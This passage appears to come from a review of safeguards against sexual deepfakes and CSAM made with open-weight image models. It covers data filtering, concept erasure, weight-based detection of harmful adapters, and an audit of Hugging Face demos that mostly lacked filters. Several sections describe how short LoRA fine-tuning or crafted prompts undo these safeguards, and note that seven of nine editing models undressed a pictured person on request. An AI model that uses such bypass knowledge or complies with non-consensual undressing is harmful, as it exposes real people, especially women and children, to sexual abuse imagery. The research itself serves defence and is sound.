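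The reply starts with the sites' poor record of governing themselves. Civitai had prohibited sexual depictions of real people for years while its users downloaded celebrity models almost 15 million times. After it banned requests for real people's likenesses in its bounty system, some remained. The women in these files had never consented, and most had no say in how the site was run. They could request removal only if they found out that a file existed. Pressure from payment companies produced a clear rule within days. Medeiros and colleagues count payment processors among the services that the trade in such tools depends on, and recommend regulating them more strictly, along with model hosts and file-sharing services. They also warn that broad new duties can themselves cause harm.

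There is some evidence that money affects how such tools spread. Medeiros and colleagues tracked mentions of commercial "nudify" apps on Reddit, where users recruited others to earn free credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps.

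Cutting off payments has less effect on people who share adapters for free. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the makers of the celebrity models on Civitai had received only about $1,500 in tips in total. When card payments stopped, the site itself lost income, and it then removed the files. The volunteers who copied them to Hugging Face were not selling anything, so payment restrictions would not have stopped them. If Sogni is right that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency, card companies have also lost much of their influence over that site.

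A rule based on consent would fit the harm better than a ban on every real face. Performers could then publish adapters of themselves, and a site could refuse adapters made without consent. When Civitai announced its ban, it said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which might allow it to bring back some likeness models. An uploader's word would not be enough in a case like that of the man who said his requested pictures showed his wife, so such a system would need confirmation from the person pictured.

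## Can limits be built into the weights, and can harmful adapters be detected?

Developers can try to build limits into the model itself, so that everyone who downloads it gets them, instead of leaving sharing sites to judge each file by its description. Researchers have also written programs that examine an adapter's weights to work out what pictures it was trained on.

A limit in the weights works in every program that loads the model, unlike Stable Diffusion's output filter. Users can get around it only by training the model further or loading an adapter that someone else has trained. Developers can create such a limit by filtering the training data so that the model never learns a subject, or by training a finished model further to erase it.

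### Stable Diffusion 2 and its users

The web images used to train the first Stable Diffusion models included pornography and some CSAM. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images with an automatic filter. Users protested the loss of nudity, and Kamachee and colleagues also found Reddit posts saying the new model was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. One user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not make explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI resumed training on explicit material for SDXL in 2023, though the company did not state in its technical report whether it had.

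They also counted the models that Civitai users had built on each version. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Base model | Explicit models | Explicit models per worksafe model | Worksafe models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Version 1 had about 200 times as many explicit models as version 2, which Kamachee and colleagues take as evidence that filtering works. But version 1 also had about 80 times as many worksafe models, so most of the fall came from people using version 2 less for models of any kind. The ratio of explicit to worksafe models fell much less, from 0.49 to 0.20. Version 2 also had a different text encoder, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that technical changes and community preferences may have contributed. The effect of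 filtering is hard to separate from the general drop in use, because some people avoided version 2 on account of the filter.

Filtering can also fail. Alibaba states in one sentence of its technical report on the video model Wan 2.1 that it filtered all the training data by explicitness scores. Yet when Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of its models for ten families of open video models, Wan accounted for 62% of the explicit results and 41% of the safe-for-work ones. Alibaba did not answer their request for details, so nobody outside the company can tell how much explicit material the filter missed.

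### Testing a filter with a harmless stand-in

Removing CSAM from the training data is not enough to stop a model from generating it, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. The child-protection group Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have pledged to follow their recommendations.

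In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering children out of a model's training data would prevent it from generating CSAM. They could not lawfully or ethically test with CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, with the glasses representing the sexual content. They removed children from the training data, left glasses in, and then tried to make the model combine the two.

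The first difficulty was finding the pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detection methods, which examined pictures, captions or both. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures of children in a labelled sample, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a collection of two billion pictures, missing 6% of those showing children would leave millions in the data.

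The researchers then trained models with Stable Diffusion's original design on two collections of captioned pictures, once with filtering and once without. People recruited online judged whether the results showed a child wearing glasses. If each picture has a probability r of doing so, the chance of at least one success in n pictures is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the smallest n for which this reaches 95%. With r = 0.23, for example, 11 pictures give 94.4% and 12 give 95.7%, so the difficulty is 12.

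| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Pictures needed from the filtered model, with prompts from a template | 12 | 9 |
| Pictures needed from the filtered model, with prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 |
| Extra pictures needed after fine-tuning, compared with an unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |

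Even without retraining, nobody would have needed more than a dozen attempts. The filter did make raters less confident that the pictures showed a child, and they judged the children to be about 15 years old on average, compared with about 7.5 for the unfiltered models. A LoRA trained for 16 minutes on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed most of this effect. By the researchers' standard, a secure open-weight model would take about as much work to adapt as to train from scratch.

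A better detector would not have solved the problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, the model produced it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The character's name contains a Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters shuffled and got 85 successes.

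The study concludes that filtering out children gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". Its stand-in, images of children wearing glasses, can't show exactly how hard the real material would be to make. Glasses are common in photographs and change a picture very little, so a model may combine them with a child more readily than it would other things. The study also didn't test a model whose developer had removed both children and pornography. The Pokémon result suggests that fine-tuning could restore a missing subject in such a model too, but a user might have to restore both.

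The researchers also used DreamBooth to teach the models the faces of three child actors who had become famous too recently to be in the training data. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This test is weaker and could have missed a modest effect, because five members of the team judged only ten pictures per child per model.

Filtering made the model worse at some harmless uses. On LAION-Face, where every picture contains a face, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures include children. The prompts "woman" and "mother" also produced fewer young women. An earlier team had gone further and removed all people from its training data. It could not get the resulting model to draw anyone, but such a model is much less useful.

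### What people can do and what most of them do

Creţu and colleagues found that filtering does not protect open weights, while Kamachee and colleagues recommend it to developers who release them. Kamachee and colleagues cite that study and accept that enough fine-tuning can always restore explicit content, but they disagree about what counts as protection. Creţu and colleagues tested what a determined person could do, and 16 minutes of training won't stop such a person. Kamachee and colleagues looked at the behavior of a large community, in which many people give up or choose another tool when misuse takes extra work.

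Adapters weaken the second argument, because only one person has to train an adapter before others can use it. How much work filtering creates therefore depends partly on whether sharing sites accept adapters that undo it. Users could also avoid Stable Diffusion 2's filtering more easily by staying with version 1. The Civitai counts show that users made few explicit models for the filtered version, but they don't show whether users made fewer explicit pictures overall.

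Kamachee and colleagues reply that protecting new models is still useful even though old, unfiltered ones exist. Their argument is most convincing when a new model can do something the old ones can't, such as make realistic video. If the developer filters that model's training data, abusers are left with worse tools until someone retrains it or a competitor releases an unfiltered one. The case for filtering is weaker when an equally good unfiltered model is already available.

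### Erasing a subject from a finished model

Training a large model again without certain pictures is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a subject afterwards. A widely used method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reverses the guidance formula. Guidance exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes to the noise estimate. ESD trains the denoiser to go the other way whenever the prompt names the unwanted subject:

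target = e_uncond − η(e_subject − e_uncond)

A frozen copy of the original model supplies both estimates, and η sets the strength. If the original model estimates one of the latent's numbers as 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.30 with the subject's name, then with η = 1 the target is 0.20 − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.10. After training, naming the subject in a prompt moves the picture away from that subject.

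Erasing a concept can also damage related subjects. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* that pushing a model's output for "nudity" towards its output for an empty prompt also disturbs "person", and can change the layout of the scene. They instead edit each unwanted picture to change only the unwanted feature, for instance by adding clothes to a nude person, and train the model towards the edited version.

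Erasure works less well on the fast models that many people now run at home. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) compared slower models with versions trained to generate a picture in four steps. The table gives the share of pictures that a nudity detector flagged, using 1,000 prompts for explicit content. DICE is Ziv and Sharif's own erasure method, designed for fast models.

| Model | Steps | No erasure | ESD | DICE |
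|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | – |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 4 | 23.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

Turbo, the fast version of Large, made more explicit pictures than Large both before and after erasure with ESD. One likely reason is that training for speed builds guidance into the weights. This changes the direction of the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, so ESD pushes the model the wrong way. Fast models were also more sensitive to small changes in their weights.

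DICE did much better, but it is uncertain how much explicit content remained. Stable Diffusion's old output filter, which Ziv and Sharif used as a second detector, still flagged 43% of Turbo's pictures after DICE, down from 66%. That filter is known for false alarms, so the true figure is probably lower. With prompts designed to get around erasure, the nudity detector flagged 12% to 50% of the pictures made after DICE, depending on the model and the attack.

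Fine-tuning is the harder test for open weights. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used a harmless subject, Van Gogh's style. The researchers erased the style from six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a different method for each, and then trained a LoRA to bring it back. Their own method initially kept the style out of 99% of pictures, but this fell to 0% after 100 training steps with one picture each. Four other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, while AdvUnlearn fell only from 92% to 72.5%. The researchers suggest that quick recovery could be useful if a developer no longer needs the erasure, but it is a serious weakness in a safety measure.

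Other results are more encouraging. Ziv and Sharif found that training a LoRA to undo erasure had little effect on DICE. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit pictures while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. These tests cover only particular training runs, and someone with more time or a different method might still succeed. Even so, the methods differ greatly, so a developer who reports only that a model has "unlearned" something has not said how long the change would last.

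Erasure is more secure on a hosted service, where customers cannot retrain the model. Civitai uses a form of it against CSAM in its own image generator, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026). Developers of open models rarely report anything similar. Black Forest Labs does, but Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of erasure or other protective training in the English-language reports on ten popular open video models. The developers of those video models also did not report testing whether fine-tuning would restore explicit content.

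### Checking an adapter without making a picture

A sharing site that suspects an adapter of producing CSAM needs a way to test it without generating images. In the United States and some other countries, even a failed attempt to generate CSAM is a crime, whatever the reason, unless the law specifically permits the tester to do so.

The simplest way to detect harmful adapters is file-hash matching, which compares each upload's hash with those of known harmful files. It takes little computing power and almost never flags the wrong file, but it finds only exact copies. Police and websites also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures. These hashes can recognise a known abuse picture after someone has resized it, but they can't recognise a newly generated one.

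To find new adapters, a program has to examine what the training changed. Africa and colleagues try to recover, from the weights alone, the direction that an adapter adds to a layer's output when its cue is present. Suppose an adapter makes this change to a two-by-two weight matrix:

ΔW = [3 6; 4 8]

In the adapter's matrix [3 6; 4 8], the semicolon separates the rows. The input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 4), and the input (0, 1) gives (6, 8). Every input gives a multiple of (3, 4), which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the adapter's maker halves its strength, the matrix becomes [1.5 3; 2 4]. If a different cue sets off the same change, the matrix might be [6 3; 8 4], but the direction is still (0.6, 0.8) in both cases.

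A real adapter adds several directions at each layer. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, separates them and orders them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here each v is a cue, each u is the direction that the cue adds to the output, and each σ is a strength, in descending order. Africa and colleagues keep only u₁, the leading singular vector. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they compute it in 16 cross-attention layers and join the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. They then train a simple classifier to identify the kind of adapter from its list. The method runs on an ordinary processor and doesn't require running the image model.

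### How accurate the weight test is

Africa and colleagues trained only harmless adapters. Their main collection has 957 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering faces of different ages, plant and animal groups, birds, scenes, objects, textures and aerial views of land. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier could not rely on them. The 300 face adapters used artificial faces of children, young people and adults, and stood in for CSAM.

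The main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random adapter of the right kind than to a random adapter of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.993 for telling the three age groups apart and 0.976 across the seven categories. Labeling each file correctly is harder than ranking pairs, so everyday results would look worse than these scores. When the classifier had to choose one of the seven categories, it was right about 76% of the time, averaged over the categories.

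The researchers then gave the age classifier 627 adapters that had nothing to do with age, and it correctly gave none of them a confident label. With only 627 tests, though, the true error rate could still be almost 0.5%. At that rate, a site that screened 100,000 such adapters would have nearly 500 false alarms.

The classifier also did well in some harder tests. Lowering the precision of the weights or adding random noise to them barely changed the scores. When the researchers hid the age group behind a secret trigger word in 60 adapters, the classifier still scored 0.96 for children, but only 0.68 for young people. It gave higher child scores to adapters trained on a larger share of pictures of children, but the score passed 0.5 only when that share reached about 55%. An adapter with a smaller share could go unnoticed.

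The largest limitation is that the classifier detects adapters trained on children's faces, which are only a stand-in for adapters that combine children and sexual content. Parents who make storybook pictures of their own child would produce the same kind of adapter. Africa and colleagues say their results do not guarantee success with adapters that do combine the two. Each of their adapters had a single subject, whereas people often merge adapters or train one on several subjects. The test also doesn't cover adapters that change only the text encoder, and each base model needs its own classifier.

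Detection may also be less accurate for adapters trained on pictures from unfamiliar sources. A classifier trained to recognise bird adapters scored 0.957 when its training data included adapters from both picture collections used in the test. When it was trained on adapters from one collection and tested on adapters from the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which it was trained on. This drop could matter in practice because adapters on a sharing site come from thousands of private collections. The researchers also found two other ways to evade the test that worked moderately well, but withheld the details.

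### A test on real CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues did test their method on adapters made for CSAM. They worked through organisations that were legally authorised to hold the files, and did not possess any themselves. Their method, Gaussian probing, runs the image model with the adapter loaded but never finishes a picture. The program gives the denoiser random noise and no prompt, records the numbers in its inner layers over several rounds, and stops before the decoder. It repeats this with many noise samples, averages the records and passes them to a classifier:

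Φ = (1/m)(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_m)

Here H is the average record for one noise sample, and m is the number of samples. The researchers chose not to search for noise samples that would make harmful adapters easier to recognise, because the search might lead towards CSAM and a court might see it as an attempt to produce such material.

The dataset contained 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1 Dev, plus about 1,000 worksafe and adult adapters from Civitai for comparison. The classifier caught every CSAM adapter. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the worksafe adapters for the two older models and 4.21% for FLUX. It also flagged a few per cent of the adult adapters, but some of these may have been trained on CSAM.

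A classifier that missed 15% of such adapters would still catch all 18 about one time in 20. The researchers describe the results as evidence that the groups can be told apart, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. False alarms matter more for a busy site. At the FLUX rate, 100,000 worksafe adapters would produce about 4,200 wrong flags. Moderators could not check these by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on descriptions, training records and questions to the uploader.

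Suriyakumar and colleagues also showed why a classifier should not rely on an adapter's size, even though size helps to identify explicit adapters. On Civitai, explicit adapters tended to have higher ranks and larger weight changes than worksafe ones. A classifier that used compressed copies of the raw weights scored 0.920, partly by relying on this difference. When the researchers rescaled all the adapters to the same size, its score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's score rose from 0.924 to 0.943. Africa and colleagues' test also discards size and keeps only directions.

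| | File-hash matching | Leading singular vector | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can find new adapters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs the image model | No | No | Yes, but makes no picture |
| Result on CSAM adapters | Finds exact copies of known files | Not tested | Caught all 126 |
| False alarms | Practically none | None in 627 unrelated adapters | Up to 4.21% of worksafe adapters |

Africa and colleagues compared the two weight-based methods on their own harmless adapters. Their own method scored higher on age (0.993 against 0.967), while Gaussian probing scored slightly higher across the seven categories (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the two raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995. Gaussian probing is much slower. In this comparison it used 1,024 noise samples with 30 rounds each, or 30,720 runs of the denoiser per adapter, which is about as much work as generating 300 pictures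 with 50 steps and ordinary guidance. A site could match hashes first, test every remaining adapter with the leading vector, and use Gaussian probing only for doubtful cases. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) also proposes combining several kinds of evidence, but leaves the experiments to later work.

All these methods check one file at a time, so a sharing site can't use them to detect harm that arises only when a user loads two harmless adapters together.

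### Files that no sharing site sees

Screening also depends on someone submitting the file. In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 models available on a single dark web forum. Some imitated identified victims of child sexual abuse, and others child actors, influencers or athletes. The operators of such a forum have no reason to screen uploads, since its users come for these files. The files are also small enough for users to share privately, where no site could check them.

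The figure covers one forum at one time, so it doesn't show how many such models exist or how many people used the ones counted. It is still larger than the 126 CSAM adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues had for all three of their base models.

Detection could still help once investigators have the files. Even if someone has removed an adapter's name, description and training record, the learned change has to stay in the weights for the adapter to work. Police could use a weight test to pick out suspicious adapters on a seized computer without generating any images, then give the hashes of confirmed files to public sites to block exact copies. Africa and colleagues have asked law-enforcement agencies to try their method in more realistic conditions.

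## Hosted demos, cloud services and licences: who has to install the filter

When a model runs on someone else's computer, the owner can install a filter that users cannot remove. Many people use open-weight models this way, through free demos or rented graphics cards, because their own computers are too slow or they don't want to install anything.

When someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to an online editor and asks for a nude version, the deployer receives both the photograph and the request, so it can refuse them or block the finished picture. It can also rewrite a doubtful prompt into a harmless one, but an innocent user may then get something different from what they wanted. Rewriting alone also doesn't check the finished picture.

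Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress people. Google and OpenAI each developed their own model and run the service that offers it. With open weights, different people often do these two jobs, and each can leave installing the filter to someone else.

The table compares home use with three kinds of hosting. A partner node is a ComfyUI node that sends a request to another company's model. A custom Build is a customer's own set of nodes, models and adapters, running on the computers of Comfy Org, ComfyUI's developer.

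| How a person runs the model | Who writes the code around the model | Who provides the computer |
|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI at home | Comfy Org and the authors of custom nodes | The user |
| Demo on Hugging Face | The demo's author | Usually Hugging Face |
| Partner node in ComfyUI | The company that offers the model | That company |
| Custom Build on Comfy Cloud | Comfy Org, node authors and sometimes the customer | Comfy Org |

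### Demos on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts free browser demos called Spaces, which anyone can publish. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the site had 1.5 million Spaces and over 2.9 million models by July 2026. They audited Spaces for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, while the European Union was preparing to ban nudifying tools.

A search for demos tagged as not safe for work found Spaces that openly offered to undress people in photographs. Users had also published comparisons that rated undressing services on cost and on how well they preserved the person's face. Bouchaud and Semenzin are concerned about non-consensual intimate images (NCII), not sexual images as such, and they looked at whether ordinary editing demos prevented NCII.

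### Few filters in the code

On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the source code of those that output images or video for any checks on inputs or outputs. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

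Only 3% of the Spaces, about 15, had an output filter in their code. None checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Most of the filters were Stable Diffusion's safety checker from 2022.

GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and Bouchaud and Semenzin give no error rate for this step. But even if it missed as many filters as it found, only 6% of the Spaces would have had one. The review could also have missed safeguards outside the code. A Space can pass requests to an outside service with its own filters, and a developer may have built limits into the model's weights. Some Spaces, such as a tool that only removes backgrounds, may not need a filter.

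Sampling the most-liked Spaces suits a study of what many visitors encounter, but the result may not apply to the rest of the 1.5 million, whose creators could be more or less careful. The audit also excluded private Spaces and those that require permission to enter.

Missing filters would matter little if the models could not make explicit pictures, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested whether they could. They identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person with one plain request to undress her. Seven of the top nine models complied.

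The nine models were chosen for their high ranking and are too few to estimate a rate for all editing models. Still, limits in the weights did not make up for missing filters in most of these leading demos. The result may also be too favourable to the other two models, since the researchers did not try to get around refusals.

### What visitors asked for

The third part of the audit measured demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces of their own and recorded what visitors submitted over a week. They did not advertise sexual content, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. The Spaces generated nothing and returned an error message to every request.

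After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. To limit their own exposure to disturbing material, they used Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model that accepts both text and images, to sort the requests, and checked some of its answers by hand. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of request | Published share | Approximate number |
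|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of all submissions therefore asked the Space to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. The other submissions were ordinary requests, such as restoring an old photograph.

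Fifty-three requests about minors would be 4.9% of the total. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives the share as "up to 4.5%". The small difference could come from a later correction, but the exact count is uncertain anyway because age is hard to judge from a photograph.

The low share of recognisable people fits what Cui and colleagues found on 4chan, where most of the sexual fakes seemed to show non-celebrities. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people, how many were AI-generated, or whether anyone pictured had consented.

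The 73% is a share of requests, not of people. Every attempt failed, so some visitors probably reworded their request and tried again, and each new wording counted separately. A few persistent people could have raised the percentage considerably. The researchers deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, which protected visitors' privacy but made it impossible to count them.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such demos because theirs were not presented as sexual. This is doubtful, since a working photo editor may attract regular visitors with ordinary tasks, while an unknown one that always fails may mostly attract people trying one demo after another. Their percentage is good evidence that ordinary-looking Spaces receive many abusive requests, but a weak estimate of the share of such requests across the site.

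The three parts of the audit also used different samples, so multiplying their percentages wouldn't show how many abusive pictures Hugging Face's Spaces produced. The experiment does show that a Space's author can read every request and refuse it, as Bouchaud and Semenzin could.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* had presented consent as a guiding idea, including consent to how people's identities are represented. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company accepted that a host bears responsibility for harm it may amplify, and said it weighed the tensions in each context.

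The rules leave much of the prevention to the people who upload models and demos. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, users must take active steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation material. This duty would seem to cover an editing tool that will undress anyone in a photograph. Uploaders could try to meet the duty without a filter, but a warning on the page would not stop the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded.

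Bouchaud and Semenzin sent Hugging Face their findings before publication and included some of its feedback in the report. WIRED covered the audit on 28 July. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which draws on that article, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

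This claim rests on a real difficulty. Each Space is its author's own program and can receive requests and return results in many ways, so Hugging Face has no single place where it could read every prompt and examine every picture. But it could take narrower measures, such as supplying a standard filter and requiring it in image-editing Spaces that run on its hardware, or removing Spaces that fail a test.

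Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked whether the company had ever tried filtering prompts or scanning outputs, and exactly what had prevented it from doing so. She wanted to know what roles Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service each had in preventing misuse. She asked for answers by 20 August.

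Her last question was how someone could tell Hugging Face that a tool on its site had produced intimate images of them. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Other users can add evidence there, but it is a poor channel for someone who would have to describe sexual images of themselves in public.

France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

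### Testing demos from the outside

A host can test a Space by using it as a visitor would, without reading its code or its visitors' requests. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that does this automatically. The group ran it on Hugging Face Spaces and found some that could produce NCII.

The prototype can't rely on a nudity detector alone, because people also make sexual pictures for legitimate purposes. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain that it must also check whether the person in the uploaded picture is still recognisable in the result. It would then fail a demo that undresses the person in a photograph, but not one that draws nude figures from a written description.

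A Space is easier to judge than an adapter because it is a complete tool whose behaviour a tester can observe. If a Space failed the test, Hugging Face could ask its author to add a filter and then retest it, instead of deleting it outright.

Testing has limits too. An author can change a Space's code afterwards, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests. A Space may also block one wording of a request but allow another, and a tester can't try every wording. Still, seven of the nine leading models complied with the first plain request, so even a simple test would have identified them.

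Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones online. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker also mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. NVIDIA is far richer, so cost is now a weaker reason for not testing Spaces.

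### Licences that require a filter

A model's developer can use the licence to make deployers install a filter. The original Stable Diffusion licence did not, but the licence for the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein requires filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs only encourages filters for the 4-billion-parameter version.

A hobbyist who puts the larger model in a public Space without any checks breaks the licence even if every visitor behaves well, whereas leaving out the filter with the smaller model is not in itself a breach. Reviewing results by hand might suit a design studio that makes a few dozen pictures a day, but one person could hardly keep up with strangers using a free demo at all hours.

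The clause makes a breach easier to prove, because the developer can check for the required filter by reading a public Space's code or testing the Space. If the licence only banned harmful uses, the developer would have to find out what someone had made. The clause does not guarantee that the filter is any good, however. A deployer might add Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, which has known gaps but is free and takes only a few lines of code.

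Only the developer can enforce the licence, by writing to the demo's author, asking Hugging Face to take the Space down, or going to court. If a visitor misuses someone's photograph, that person is not a party to the licence and would normally have to rely on other laws. The developer may not want to spend money pursuing a hobbyist, and a popular free demo also advertises the developer's model.

A business customer is easier to hold to such terms than someone who downloads free weights and puts them in a demo. Black Forest Labs invites companies to contact it about commercial weights for FLUX 3 Image, so it knows who these customers are, and they could lose a paid agreement if they break the terms. It may never learn the name of someone who uses the free weights.

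Hugging Face can act faster than a licensor because it can disable a Space or suspend its author without going to court. Its rules apply whatever the model's licence says. Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed code, not licences, so their finding that 97% of Spaces had no filter doesn't show how many breached a licence.

### Partner models inside a local workflow

ComfyUI users can combine their own models with hosted ones in a single workflow. ComfyUI's changelog for the first half of 2026 lists partner nodes for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and many others. A partner node looks like any other box in the graph, but it sends its inputs over the internet to the company that offers the model and gets the result back.

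For example, someone advertising a chair could cut it out of a photograph with a local model, use a partner node to place it in a living room, and enlarge the result with another local model. The partner company receives the cut-out chair and the prompt, so it can check both and refuse the request, and it can check the living room picture before returning it.

A partner company's filter covers only what passes through its servers, even though ComfyUI presents the whole workflow as one program. A user can get a harmless portrait from the partner's model, since nothing in it would trigger the filter, and then alter it at home with a sexual adapter without the company seeing that step.

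On 3 June 2026, ComfyUI added support for Ideogram 4's open weights and, in the same update, a partner node for Ideogram's cloud service. Ideogram could enforce a filter only on the cloud version.

Hosted models are also easier to withdraw. ComfyUI removed its nodes for Moonvalley's models in April 2026 and the beta versions of Grok's models in June. The changelog does not include reasons, so these removals can't be counted as safety enforcement, but a company could withdraw an unsafe hosted model just as quickly.

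### Comfy Cloud

Comfy Cloud runs the whole workflow on Comfy Org's computers. Comfy Org opened it to customers' own set-ups on 18 November 2026 (Sun, 2026, *Your custom ComfyUI is now in Comfy Cloud*). A team packages its custom nodes, models and LoRAs into a Build, chooses a graphics card and opens the result in a browser. The team can also start from a snapshot of ComfyUI on a desktop computer, and the builder finds the nodes and models that set-up needs.

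A team can now store a private LoRA on Comfy Org's network instead of on a private computer, and give all its artists access. When the team updates the Build, every artist gets the new version.

Comfy Org is then a deployer and can check more than a sharing site can. When a customer uploads a LoRA, Comfy Org could compare its hash with those of known harmful files or examine its weights. While a workflow runs, it could check prompts, uploaded photographs and finished pictures. It would also see which adapters a customer combines, so it could detect harm that it could not find by checking each file alone.

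Payment gives Comfy Org another means of control. Custom Builds require a paid plan, and renting a graphics card costs $1.75 to $11.23 an hour, billed by the second. At the lowest rate, a picture that takes 20 seconds costs about one cent on top of the subscription, so the price would not deter many people. But paying usually leaves a record of who the customer is, and Comfy Org can close the account.

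Comfy Org faces some of the same difficulties as Hugging Face because it also runs other people's code. Its published list of supported custom nodes limits what it has to examine, but a Build can also include a team's private nodes. These can process images in ways Comfy Org did not anticipate, so a filter that works in a standard workflow may not work in every Build.

A filter could also block lawful professional work. A studio making a horror film may need pictures of injuries, and an advertising agency may upload photographs of models who have signed contracts. Comfy Org would need to know about those contracts to tell the agency's request from an abusive one. Studios may also object to strangers reviewing unreleased work. Automatic checks for known CSAM would raise fewer objections than a general filter for nudity or violence, but they would not detect new images of an adult who hasn't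 consented.

Sun's announcement covers hardware, prices and teamwork, but describes no content filters. It presents Comfy Cloud as a way for creative teams to keep control over every step, including the choice of models. If Comfy Org refuses a job, a customer with a powerful enough graphics card can run the same set-up at home.

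## Laws that reach models, tools and services

A law, unlike a licence, applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Most laws on sexual deepfakes at first covered the pictures and the people who shared them. In 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union extended theirs to the software that makes the pictures.

### Making and sharing a picture

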